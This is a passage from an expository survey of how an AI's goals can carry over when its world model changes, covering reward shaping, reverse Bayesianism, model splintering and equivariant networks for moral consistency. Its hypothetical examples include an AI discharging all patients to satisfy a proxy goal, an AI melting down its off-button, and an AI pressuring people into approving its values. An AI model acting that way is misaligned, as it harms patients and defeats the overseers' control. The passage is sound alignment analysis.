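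A change of model can easily cause such a mismatch, for instance if the new model uses shorter time steps. An agent that switches from yearly steps with γ = 0.9 to monthly steps needs a γ of about 0.991 to stay equally patient. If it kept the shaping term from its yearly model, its reward would fall each month by about 0.09 times the potential of its current state.

### Rewards that survive new dynamics

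Redistribution is possible only if the reward depends on the successor state, so Theorem 4.2 does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current state, or only on the state and action. De Blanc's utilities are of this kind because they are defined on states.

Some shaping remains, however, and can be harmful. Suppose action a in state s always leads to the state T(s, a). The shaping term is then γh(T(s, a)) − h(s), which a designer or a learning algorithm can store as a function of s and a. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this reward may no longer preserve the optimal policy when the dynamics change. The agent still receives the potential h of the state where the action used to lead.

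Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations of skilled behaviour. They call a learned reward *disentangled* from the dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. Their main theorem assumes that the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the current state, and that both produce the same policy in the training environment. (The policy in question includes some deliberate randomness, so that it reveals how much better one action is than another.)

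The theorem also requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them. A reward that depends only on the current state can include a shaping term only if all the successors of each state have the same potential. Because all states are linked, the potential must then be the same everywhere, so the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant and is disentangled under all dynamics.

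Shaping that uses the actual successor depends on s′, yet it preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics, by the result of Ng, Harada and Russell. The converse that Fu and colleagues also state, that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend on the state alone, is therefore too strong. Shaping causes harm when it has the old dynamics built in. An agent that expects to revise its dynamics should therefore count two reward functions as the same goal only if they differ by positive scaling and by shaping that uses the actual successor.

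The AIRL algorithm learns a reward and a separate shaping term, so that the shaping term can absorb any shaping in the demonstrations. In tests on random environments with 16 states and four actions, the version with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and its policy stayed optimal under new transition probabilities. The version whose reward could also depend on actions did only slightly better than random after the change.

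In a harder test, AIRL learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forwards, and the researchers then disabled and shrank two of the ant's legs. On the altered ant, a policy copied from the original scored −58.8. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3 by turning the ant to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, and one trained on the true reward scored 315.5. The learned reward therefore still led the ant to move forwards, but with less than half the score achieved using the true reward. Restricting the reward to states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, it cut AIRL's score from 1,839.8 to 891.9.

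*f-IRL* (2020) gives the same kind of guarantee for a different algorithm. It adopts the definition of disentangled rewards and proves that the algorithm's state-only reward matches the true one up to a constant. Skalse and Abate's impossibility results don't contradict this, because they allow rewards that depend on the successor state.

The guarantee then depends on whether the true goal is about states alone. A person may also care how the agent reached a state, for instance whether it broke a promise. Skalse and colleagues note that adding states can usually turn a goal about transitions into one about states. For example, the designer could split "arrived" into "arrived honestly" and "arrived by breaking a promise". But that changes the ontology, so the guarantee holds only if the ontology already contains every distinction the person cares about.

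When a new model refines the old one, the problem of averages returns even for state-only goals. The old reward for carbon constrains at most the average reward over its isotopes. Only about one carbon atom in a trillion is carbon-14, so giving carbon-14 a reward of minus a billion would lower the average by only about 0.001. Comparing the new reward with the old one on ordinary carbon would hardly reveal this change, but it would matter greatly to an agent that could make diamonds from pure carbon-14.

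### Removing ambiguity by assuming a symmetry

When the evidence fits many reward functions, a designer can rule some out by assuming a symmetry. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this succeeds. They consider a person who gives feedback on an AI's behaviour but may see or understand only part of it. Their *belief model* of this person has four parts:

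- a set of features that the person might care about;
- a map λ from each course of events to the strength of every feature in it, which they call the person's ontology;
- a map ε from each observation to the strengths that the person believes are present;
- the set of rewards for features that the designer considers possible.

The value of a course of events is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by the reward for that feature. The person's feedback is the same sum, but with the strengths the person believes the features have. Ambiguity remains if some permitted change to the rewards alters the value of real events without changing any of the feedback.

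Lang and Forré give the example of a child, Alice, who rates stories. Each story may have rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness or moral lessons, and each feature has its own reward. If Alice rates three stories, none of them scary, her ratings can determine three of the rewards but not the one for scariness. Lang and Forré then suppose that a child's liking for scariness is always the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons. Alice's ratings give moral lessons −1, so scariness gets +1 and the ambiguity disappears. But her ratings would have been the same if she hated scary stories, so all the information about scariness came from the assumption.

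A designer will rarely know a person's real features, so Lang and Forré ask when a substitute model is good enough. A substitute *covers* the true model if it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. They show in Theorem 3.5 that a substitute covers the true model exactly when there is a *morphism*, a linear map that turns each permitted reward in the true model into a permitted reward in the substitute that gives the same values for all events and the same feedback on all observations.

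A *linear ontology translation* guarantees a morphism. It is a linear map ψ from the substitute's features to the person's that satisfies ψ∘λ′ = λ and ψ∘ε′ = ε, where λ′ and ε′ are the substitute's maps. The second equation keeps the translation consistent with the person's beliefs, including mistaken ones. The morphism is the transpose of ψ, so features map from the substitute to the person and rewards map the other way, as with De Blanc's φ. If the substitute covers the true model and has no ambiguity, any permitted reward that fits the feedback gives the right values. Lang and Forré suggest taking the substitute's features from a large neural network, but haven't tested this.

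### The hand and the button

The main example of symmetry is a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. The hand starts diagonally opposite the button, and each of the AI's three actions either moves the hand or presses. The person wants the AI to press when the hand is on the button, which gives a reward of 1. The person watches from below, so they can see presses and whether the hand and button are on the left or the right, but not which row each is in.

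Lang and Forré assume that the person doesn't care about the orientation of the scene. The square's four rotations and four reflections group the 16 arrangements into three orbits: hand on the button, hand next to it, and hand diagonally opposite. The designer also knows that only presses can earn a reward, so the only unknowns are the rewards for a press in each of the three orbits.

Three observations determine them:

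1. The person sees three presses and no movement. The hand must still be diagonally opposite the button, so the feedback is three times the reward for pressing there.
2. The person sees nothing happen, then two presses. The first action was either a push against one of two walls or an unseen move between rows, so there is a one-third chance that the hand is now next to the button. With the diagonal reward known, the feedback gives the reward for pressing next to the button.
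3. The person sees nothing happen, then a sideways move, then a press. There is a one-third chance that the hand is on the button and a two-thirds chance that it is next to it, so the feedback gives the last reward.

A substitute model can use all 16 arrangements but permit only rewards invariant under the symmetries. This model covers the person's model and has no ambiguity either. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity returns without the restriction, using a reward of +1 for pressing in one arrangement with the hand next to the button and −1 for pressing in its upside-down mirror image. From below, the person always considers the two arrangements equally likely. The +1 and −1 therefore cancel in every observation, and adding this reward to the true reward changes none of the feedback.

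The same cancellation causes an error if the person does care about orientation. Suppose pressing the button is worth 3 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, where it sets off an alarm. From below, each press is equally likely to be in either row, so the person's feedback reflects the average value of 1 and is identical to that of someone who values both presses at 1. The symmetric model fits this feedback perfectly and indicates no ambiguity, but its answer is wrong. The AI will press the button in both rows and average 1, when it could average 1.5 by pressing it only in the top row.

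The guarantee fails because the symmetric model doesn't cover this person. The unrestricted model does, but it leaves the two people indistinguishable. Lang and Forré describe this as a general trade-off in which a broader model is more likely to cover the truth but leaves more ambiguity. More feedback from below would not help, but a second camera at the side would, because the person could then see the rows and rate them differently, and the designer would learn that the symmetry was false.

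## Preferences when new possibilities come to light

An agent can discover outcomes or actions that it had never considered, whereas a second camera would only help the person see more of a scene whose possible arrangements they already knew. Standard Bayesian theory describes how an agent rules out possibilities as evidence arrives, but it has no rule for adding one. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes axioms for which preferences and beliefs should stay fixed when an agent's list of possibilities grows.

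### How the state space grows

Karni and Vierø start with a list of the acts an agent can choose and a list of the consequences it knows about. A *state*, in their sense, specifies which consequence each act would bring. The agent assigns probabilities to states and utilities to consequences. De Blanc's states are instead conditions of the world, and the agent assigns utilities to them.

With two acts and two consequences there are four states, since a state specifies the consequence of each act. Adding a third consequence keeps those four states and creates five more, for a total of nine. Adding a third act instead splits each of the four original states in two, according to what the new act would bring, for a total of eight. Syphilis was a new consequence for Europeans after Columbus. Option trading was a new act, but it led to familiar consequences, gains and losses of money. An agent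 may also find that an act can have a consequence it had thought impossible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, unaware that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

At every stage, the agent must rank its options by expected utility. Three more axioms connect its preferences before and after a discovery:

- *Invariant risk preferences*: the agent ranks lotteries over the old consequences as it did before.
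- *Awareness consistency*: if two acts have the same results in all the new states, the agent ranks them by their results in the old states, as it did before.
- *Projection consistency*: when a new act splits the old states, the agent treats a bet on an old state like a bet on the group of new states that replaced it.

Awareness consistency determines how beliefs change. If two acts have the same results in the new states, those states add the same amount to both expected utilities and cancel out. The agent is left comparing the acts over the old states, using its new probabilities, and the comparison must come out as it did with the old probabilities. That can hold for every such pair of acts only if

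π1(s)/π1(t) = π0(s)/π0(t)

for any two old states s and t that the agent considered possible. Here π0 and π1 are its probabilities before and after the discovery.

For example, suppose the four old states had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent now assigns the five new states a total probability of 0.25. The old states' probabilities fall to 0.3, 0.225, 0.15 and 0.075. If the agent later rules out the new states, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original probabilities, which explains the name "reverse Bayesianism". The axioms don't determine the figure of 0.25. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine an agent's starting probabilities either.

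Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the result to discoveries that also rule out some old states. If a new model completely replaces the old one, however, no old states remain, so there are no ratios to preserve.

### A new outcome and a split outcome

Suppose an agent knows of two outcomes, A with utility 0 and B with utility 1, and then discovers a third, C. By the first axiom, it must still prefer whichever lottery over A and B gives the better chance of B. Its new utility function therefore matches the old one on A and B up to a positive affine transformation, so we can keep the values 0 and 1. The utility of C can be any number c.

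If c is 200, the agent will give up a certain B for a gamble that gives C with a 1% chance and A otherwise, because that gamble is worth 2. If c is −1,000, the agent will choose a certain A over a gamble that gives C with a 0.1% chance and B otherwise, because that gamble is worth −0.001. Both agents satisfy all the axioms, but discovering C has come to dominate their behaviour in opposite ways.

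De Blanc's method narrows the range of c. If φ maps A to A and B to B, then C gets a weighted average of their utilities, so c lies between 0 and 1. But this assumes that nothing the agent discovers can be better than B or worse than A. Another way to settle c is to count newly conceived states as unsatisfactory, a rule found in work modelled on gauge symmetry. The designer can also set c by comparing one of the three states with a gamble between the other two. If C is as good as a 30% chance of B with A otherwise, then c is 0.3. If a 30% chance of C with A otherwise is as good as B, then c is 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

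In a follow-up paper, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster's 1966 complaint that, in consumer theory, even a complete map of someone's preferences among existing goods gave "absolutely no information" about the map that includes a new good. They answer that in their theory the agent's attitudes to risk and its relative beliefs about old events carry over, which is true, but neither determines c.

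The axioms constrain the new utilities even less when an old outcome splits. Suppose the agent learns that B was really two outcomes, B1 and B2. Invariant risk preferences covers lotteries over consequences on both the old and new lists, and only A is on both. The only lottery over A alone is A for certain, so the axiom places no limit on the new utilities.

To get a constraint, someone must specify what B corresponds to in the new list. If B1 and B2 are both versions of B, each can inherit B's utility of 1, as in the formula U0(φ(s)). If B was B1 all along, B1 gets 1 and B2 is a new outcome whose utility is still open, like C's. If B was a gamble between them at even odds, their utilities must average 1, which allows 1 and 1 but also 11 and −9. The axioms are consistent with all three readings.

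How to read the original preference depends on what the outcomes are. A woman who treasures letters from her daughter, and learns that some are forgeries, will probably go on valuing only the genuine ones. A diamond collector who learns that carbon has different isotopes may go on valuing all diamonds as before. In both cases one outcome has become two, so a rule based only on the form of the split must treat the two cases alike.

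Splitting can also remove the protection that the first axiom gives to old preferences. Families once preferred a house insulated with asbestos to a cold one. When they learned that asbestos causes lung disease, "warm house" split into "warm house, healthy family" and "warm house, sick family", and they had good reason to change their minds. The axiom permits this because "warm house" is no longer on the list of outcomes. But an agent could abandon any old preference by describing the outcomes involved more finely.

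### Whether old ratios should stay fixed

Philosophers have mostly discussed the rule about beliefs, but their examples also bear on values. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a guest in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives each man a 0.5 probability of being the singer. Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, so the probability that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. The guest then realizes there might be another tenant. It seems reasonable to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, for example at a third each. The probability that a tenant is singing then rises to two thirds.

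In Mahtani's other example, someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes the tails side always shows a lion. They therefore give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then they learn that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Heads and tails should stay at 0.5, and only the probability of lion should fall.

The two examples have the same form: the landlord corresponds to heads, "a tenant" to tails and Bob to the lion. Yet the guest should preserve the ratio of landlord to Bob, while the coin-watcher should preserve the ratio of heads to tails. If the guest also preserved the ratio of landlord to "a tenant", or the coin-watcher the ratio of heads to lion, the other tenant or Stonehenge would get a probability of zero. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could give the right result in both cases.

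Karni and Vierø's theorems can still give the right answers if someone first classifies each discovery. If the other tenant counts as a new possibility beside Bob and the landlord, the ratio of Bob's probability to the landlord's stays the same. If Stonehenge counts as a subdivision of tails, the probability of heads stays at 0.5. But if Stonehenge counts as a new possibility beside heads and lion, the probability that a fair coin lands tails rises above 0.5. The answers therefore depend largely on the classification, which the axioms take as given.

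Mahtani thinks the missing information lies in attitudes the person already had without being conscious of them. Learning of another tenant would hardly surprise someone visiting what looks like a shared flat for the first time, but it would astonish an old friend who knows the flat well.

In other counterexamples, a discovery acts as evidence about an old question. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house and suspects an affair, until another friend suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party. In another case, someone wonders whether the local cinema will show a thriller or a comedy in a foreign language. It then occurs to them that films differ in how difficult their language is, that the simple-minded owner probably prefers easy ones, and that thrillers tend to be easy. Suppose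 they start at 0.5 for each genre, then decide that the film has an 80% chance of being easy and that 70% of easy films but only 20% of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The ratio of the probability of a thriller to that of a comedy has changed from 1 to 1.5, although the person has only divided up possibilities they already had.

Defenders can reply that "thriller" now expresses a different proposition, so the old ratio doesn't apply to it. Steele and Stefánsson object that this would make the rule much less interesting. Defenders might also say that the filmgoer should have worked this out earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer lacked a necessary step in the reasoning before thinking of language difficulty.

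A third defence divides the change into two steps. The person first adds the new possibilities and keeps the old ratios, then revises the probabilities in a separate act of learning. Steele and Stefánsson see no reason for the second step, since no new evidence has arrived. The division would still be useful for an artificial agent, because a program could check the first step and the designers could require the agent to justify any further change. This would not help with Mahtani's cases, where the disagreement is over which ratios the first step should keep.

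Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, defends even larger changes. A person might think their friend Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, then learn that there are two kinds of liberal. With no other information, they give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, which raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from 1/3 to 1/2. Pettigrew considers this reasonable because the person would have started with these probabilities had they known all four positions. The drawback is that the result depends on how many positions are distinguished. If political scientists distinguished ten kinds of liberal, the same reasoning would raise the probability that Jan is a liberal to 10/12.

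Pettigrew also takes six arguments for ordinary Bayesian updating and applies them to growing awareness. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but for new possibilities their conclusions range from keeping every old probability to no constraint at all. Two of the arguments use the old probabilities to calculate which new ones have the highest expected value. When a possibility splits, keeping the old probabilities comes out best. When an entirely new possibility appears, the old probabilities no longer cover everything that might be true, so they can't be used to calculate expected values. An agent that used U0 to judge a proposed U1 would have a similar problem. It could check how U1 would affect its pursuit of B, but it couldn't use U0 to judge the value U1 assigns to C.

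Pettigrew concludes that old probabilities have authority only while a person still sees the world through them. A discovery can make someone stop seeing the world that way, and he thinks no norm of rationality determines when it should. An AI's designers could hardly accept the same view of its values, because they need to know beforehand which values a discovery might make it abandon.

de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism by treating all growth in awareness as learning to make finer distinctions. An agent can then start with a catch-all possibility, "something else", and divide it up as it learns. The equivalent for values is to give "something else" a utility in advance. But when the agent finds out what it contains, it faces the problem of B1 and B2 again.

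Stefánsson has since argued, in a talk based on joint work with Steele, that rationality does place strict limits on how people can expect to respond to discoveries they anticipate. Pettigrew discusses one such limit, that a person's present probability should be a weighted average of the probabilities they might later adopt. He finds this limit weak because a bizarre response to one discovery can balance an equally bizarre response to another.

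### Do people keep their ratios?

In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2022), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues report what they believe were the first experiments on how people revise their beliefs after unforeseen events. In the first, 344 students watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190, and estimated the probability of each prize. The payment scheme rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then revealed a hidden urn and emptied its 15 balls, each worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others, into the original one. Some students had heard that the original urn contained exactly two prizes, while others knew that new prizes might be added.

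The true probabilities of the old prizes fell from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, so their ratio stayed at 2 to 3. Becker and colleagues found that the students also lowered their estimates, by 0.075 to 0.136 on average, while the average ratio changed by at most 0.04 in each of the four groups. The one significant deviation came from students who had been forewarned and then saw the 375-token balls. In that group, 61 of 100 shifted their ratio in one direction and 29 in the other.

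Only 68 of the 343 students in this analysis kept their ratio exactly constant. The experiment therefore shows that people's departures from the rule mostly cancel out, which is weaker than showing that individuals follow it.

In the second experiment, 174 students drew marbles from virtual urns without knowing which colours they contained. After each draw, they estimated the share of every colour seen so far and of "any other". The ratios between their estimates again showed no significant change once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. But when a new colour appeared, the students gave it and any remaining colours a larger combined share than they had given "any other" before the draw. People often judge a possibility more likely once someone spells out what it includes.

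The first experiment also hints at how people value an unknown C. Before the second urn appeared, students who knew that new prizes might come asked for about 135 to 138 tokens to give up a draw from the original urn, while the others asked for 110. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, but they caution that asking people for a selling price tends to inflate the value they place on uncertain prospects.

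In these urns, reverse Bayesianism is correct, because adding balls doesn't change the balls already there. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), also covers situations in which the old regime itself might have changed. In those situations, people eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. None of the experiments tested whether values carry over, because every prize had a fixed monetary value.

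### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, works on the problem that the axioms leave open. He uses *model splintering* for ontological crises and any other move to new features that leaves an agent's goals poorly defined. A model's features depend on its purpose: a geologist distinguishes many kinds of rock, while a doctor walking past may notice only whether a rock blocks the path. *Concept extrapolation*, which he now discusses as "value generalisation", means extending the agent's goals sensibly to the new features.

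An AI might learn its goal from the records of a hospital where every patient is either recovered and at home or ill and on the ward. "Patients recover" and "patients are at home" fit these records equally well. If the hospital then begins to treat some ill patients at home, being at home no longer implies having recovered, and an AI that pursues the second goal could discharge everyone at once. Armstrong stresses that an AI that optimises a goal will seek out the unusual situations where the stated goal and the intended one diverge, so a combination missing from the records could become the most common one.

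An AI using concept extrapolation would notice the split, work out several goals that fit the old records, and find cases where they disagree. It could then ask a person about one of these cases, such as an ill patient at home. Until it had an answer, it could act cautiously by giving each plan the lowest score that any candidate goal assigns it. It would then get credit only for patients who are both recovered and at home. That prevents mass discharges, but the AI gets no credit for curing someone who has to stay another night.

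The number of questions can grow quickly. If n yes-or-no features always occurred together in the old data, there are 2ⁿ − 2 combinations that the AI has never seen. Two features give two new combinations, five give 30, and 20 give more than a million. The AI cannot ask about them all, so it needs a way to guess which combinations people would treat alike. It could assume a symmetry, but Lang and Forré's example of the hand and the button illustrates the risk of doing so.

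Armstrong doubts that a formal rule can replace judgement here. He gives the example of an AI built to be indifferent to being switched off. It would not resist, but it might melt down the off-button to make a commemorative coin, because its designers had specified indifference to one event and left out the purpose of the button. He thinks people can tell that some extensions of a goal are clearly better than others, even though they can't define "better" formally, and that a capable AI could learn to do the same.

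This would give the AI a way to choose a value for C, or to divide B's value between B1 and B2, which Karni and Vierø's axioms don't determine. But it is harder to check, because a program can test whether an agent still ranks lotteries over A and B as it used to, whereas the only test of an extrapolated value is whether people approve of it. Armstrong sees a difficulty with that test, because people will form many of their preferences about unfamiliar situations only when they meet them, and an AI could pressure or trick them into a particular answer. In some of those situations, people haven't yet settled what would count as pressure or trickery.

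## Equivariant neural networks as a way to enforce moral consistency

If an AI has to ask people about every unfamiliar case, a symmetry could save it many questions. Someone who has said that a theft is wrong shouldn't have to say so again when the thief has a different name. Neural networks for images already save effort this way, because one that has learned to recognise a cat in one corner of a photograph can recognise it in any other. Two LessWrong posts, the second called *Alignment from equivariance II*, propose building moral principles into language models by similar means.

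### Building a symmetry into a network

A *convolutional* network slides a *filter*, a small grid of weights, across an image and computes a score at each position. The weights are the same everywhere, so if a cat in the image moves three pixels to the right, its score does too. The network is therefore equivariant under shifts, and whatever the filter learns about cats in one place applies everywhere.

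*3D G-CNNs for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Winkels and Cohen, 2018) extends this weight sharing to rotations and reflections of medical scans. The network applies rotated copies of each filter. In the simplest two-dimensional case, with quarter turns only, each filter has four copies. Rotating the image by 90° rotates each copy's map of scores and moves it to the next copy. Later layers account for this reordering, so the whole network stays equivariant.

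Another method, *group averaging*, works with any network f, including one that someone has already trained. For a symmetry group G with |G| members, it replaces f with

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹f(gx),

where the sum runs over every g in G. For each g, the designer transforms the input, runs the network and undoes the transformation on the output, then averages the results.

Suppose the group contains only the identity and a left-right reflection, and f estimates how far left or right of centre a ball is in a picture. It puts the ball 3 cm to the right in the original picture and 5 cm to the left in the mirrored one, though the two distances should be equal. Reflecting the second answer back gives 5 cm right, and averaging that with the first answer gives 4 cm right. The same steps applied to the mirrored picture give 4 cm left, so the two averaged answers are mirror images of each other.

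The method works because G is a group. If the input is hx instead of x, for some h in G, the network runs on ghx instead of gx. As g ranges over the group, gh equals each member exactly once. The average therefore contains the same runs in a different order, and the result changes only by the action of h. If G were missing the composition of two of its members, some of the runs would differ and the proof would fail.

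### What the symmetry guarantees, and what it saves

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves a guarantee about how equivariant world models perform beyond their training data. These models predict how a scene will change after an action. Suppose that rotating a scene and an action always rotates the outcome, and that the network is equivariant under rotation. Rotating a test case then rotates both the prediction and the true outcome, so the distance between them, and therefore the error, stays the same. Training preserves this guarantee because every setting of the network's weights gives an equivariant function.

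In one test, Wang trained an equivariant network and an ordinary network with seven times as many parameters on simulated three-dimensional shapes in a limited range of orientations. Predicting that nothing would change would give an error of 1. The equivariant network had an error of 0.228 at every orientation, while the ordinary network had an error of 0.307 within the training range and 5.28 at the worst orientation outside it. On recorded movements of a real robot arm, both networks did well at the original orientations, but the ordinary network's error grew about elevenfold when Wang rotated the data at random.

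Wang stresses that a uniform error can still be large. Under the theorem, the network performs as well or as badly on the rest of the orbit as it does on familiar cases.

*Data augmentation* is a simpler alternative, in which designers train an ordinary network on transformed copies of its data. In Wang's tests, this brought errors at other orientations closer to those at the original ones, but they were still 1.06 to 1.46 times as large.

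The LessWrong posts propose equivariance mainly in the hope of saving data, and they credit Winkels and Cohen with networks that need only a tenth as much. Those networks predicted which suspicious spots on lung scans were nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. Winkels and Cohen compared an ordinary network with four equivariant ones, two using the symmetries of a cube and two using those of a box with a square base. The scores below are the average share of nodules found at seven false alarm rates.

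| Training samples | Ordinary network | Lowest of the four equivariant networks | Highest of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.252 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| 300 | 0.550 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3,000 | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.850 |
| 30,000 | 0.843 | 0.867 | 0.880 |

The tenfold figure is roughly right for this task. With 3,000 samples, three of the four equivariant networks beat the ordinary one trained on 30,000. With 300, all four came within 0.06 of the ordinary one trained on 3,000. With 30, only the two with cube symmetries came close to the ordinary one trained on 300. The ordinary network also trained on rotated and reflected copies, so equivariance reduced the data needed beyond what augmentation did. But at the largest sample size, the advantage was only 0.024 to 0.037.

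The cube's rotations are only approximate symmetries of these scans. Each point in a scan covers 1.25 mm in one direction and 0.5 mm in the other two, so turning the grid on its side distorts the lung. With 30 samples, the networks with this approximate symmetry still did best.

Language models train on far more data, and studies of larger networks have had mixed results. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared equivariant and ordinary networks on simulated collisions of rigid bodies. With augmentation and enough training, the ordinary networks used data as efficiently as the equivariant ones, but the equivariant ones did better at every computing budget tested. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) notes that networks without built-in symmetry have done well at protein folding and at predicting forces between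 atoms. In its own experiments on atomic forces, how fast error fell with scale depended on the architecture, so a larger budget doesn't necessarily let networks without built-in symmetry catch up.

Networks can also learn a symmetry that nobody built in. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) finds that, across 410 image classifiers, larger models, more data and better training increased equivariance more than changing the architecture for that purpose. The learned symmetry was weaker on new images than on training images, and weaker still on unusual ones. If language models learn moral consistency in the same way, it may be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where an AI with a new world model would need it most.

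A built-in symmetry also discards information. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that an equivariant network learns the same thing from a dataset of upright objects as from one that contains them at every angle. A network whose answer is invariant under rotation, for example, can't tell a handwritten 6 from a 9.

### Moral principles as commuting diagrams

The LessWrong proposal uses the same square diagrams that define equivariance. Suppose a language model answers a question about an embezzler, and then the same question with a different name. People draw the arrow between the two questions by judging that they are morally alike. The model's answers determine the arrows from questions to answers. If the model answers "report this person to the police" both times, it is invariant. If its answer includes the name, the model should be equivariant, meaning that the name in the answer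 changes with the name in the question.

The proposal's author thinks that training on human feedback is unlikely to produce a model that obeys every such principle, because the feedback is too scarce. A person might label it wrong for Alice to kill someone and then eat a sandwich. A model without the right symmetry may not extend that judgment to someone who kills and then eats a burrito.

The author calls this a research direction and says no method yet exists for building in moral principles. One suggestion is to start with a toy model that produces two-word sentences. The first post also says that equivariance has been confined to computer vision, which overlooks work on physics and language. For example, White and Cotterell's *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* presents an equivariant network for SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences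 of actions. Swapping "jump" and "walk" in a command should swap the corresponding actions. In SCAN, the designers can list which words to swap and how the output should change.

Group averaging already provides a way to enforce consistency across names. Suppose the group contains the identity and the swap of "Ahmed" with "Colin", and a model recommends calling the police with a probability of 0.8 for Ahmed and 0.6 for Colin. The averaged model gives 0.7 for both, and it gives the two names equal probabilities on every other question too, including ones that no tester has thought of. But if 0.6 was the right answer, the averaged model is off by 0.1 for both men.

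The designer must also know where the symmetry applies. The posts support applying it to embezzlement but express less confidence about assault, where the right follow-up questions might differ between Ahmed and Colin. For example, one might ask whether the attack on Ahmed was racist. The posts make a similar point about satellite photographs, where a network that ignored size could mistake a toy truck on a lawn for a real one.

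### The language test

Philip Kreer and Nicky Case criticised the idea at the London Institute for Safe AI. They pointed out that a slight change of wording can give a sentence a completely different representation inside a language model, while moral principles concern what the sentence means. The second post responds with a test of meaning that uses only inputs and outputs:

1. Ask the model a yes-or-no question in English, such as "Should I do X?"
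2. Tell the model to translate the question into German.
3. Ask the German question and check whether "yes" has become "ja", or "no" "nein".

For questions that need longer answers, the model also judges whether its English and German answers are reasonable translations of each other. The author would apply moral principles only to questions that pass. People would still decide which differences count as details.

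Here English and German correspond to M0 and M1, and the test checks whether the model's verdicts stay the same when the language changes. One weakness is that the same model translates, answers and, in the longer version, marks its own work. It can fail because of a mistranslation even if its verdicts are consistent, or pass with inconsistent verdicts because it marked them leniently.

People don't always pass such a test. Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, found that people facing dilemmas in a foreign language were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. They attribute this to a weaker emotional response and say that the language shouldn't matter to someone who understands the problem. A later review, *Beyond Trolleyology*, reports a meta-analysis in which the effect was very small and appeared only in dilemmas involving direct contact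 with the victim.

### When moral sameness does not form a group

Every member of a group has an inverse, but a translation that loses information does not. German uses *Freund* for both a male friend and a boyfriend, so "Should I lend my friend money?" and "Should I lend my boyfriend money?" can both become "Soll ich meinem Freund Geld leihen?" A translator can't tell from the German sentence alone which question was asked. A model whose verdicts never change under this translation must therefore give both English questions the same answer as the German one, whatever its users think about lending money to a partner. Similarly, the formula U0(φ(s)) gave the two isotopes of carbon the same value because φ mapped both to a single old state.

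Exact invariance causes more trouble when small changes are composed. Suppose an AI judges whether an employee who took money from the till should lose their job. A penny more or less never seems to matter, but if the verdict is exactly invariant under adding a penny, then repeating that step makes it the same for one penny as for a million pounds. A chain of paraphrases can drift in the same way, with each version close to the one before it but the final one about something else.

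In Wang's world models, composition is an advantage because a prediction many steps ahead is equivariant if each step is. This is safe, since any number of rotations in a row still amounts to a rotation.

A designer could try to stop the chain by averaging each amount's score only with those of its two neighbours, a penny higher and a penny lower. The three changes involved (adding a penny, subtracting a penny and leaving the amount alone) don't form a group, because adding a penny twice makes a two-penny change, which isn't one of the three. If the original score jumps from 0 to 1 at £100, the new scores around that point are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the network has three smaller jumps and is no longer invariant. Requiring exact invariance under only these three changes wouldn't stop the chain either, because if the first verdict equals the second and the second equals the third, the first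 equals the third.

When small changes can add up, a constraint weaker than invariance is more promising. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, ask for *monotonicity*, which means that as the stakes rise along a single scale, the verdict may change but may not change back. The AI can then dismiss an employee for taking £1,000 and keep one who took a penny, even if nobody can justify the exact threshold. Libert and colleagues reserve invariance for changes such as wording and punctuation, which they take to be morally irrelevant however many occur.

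### How consistent language models are

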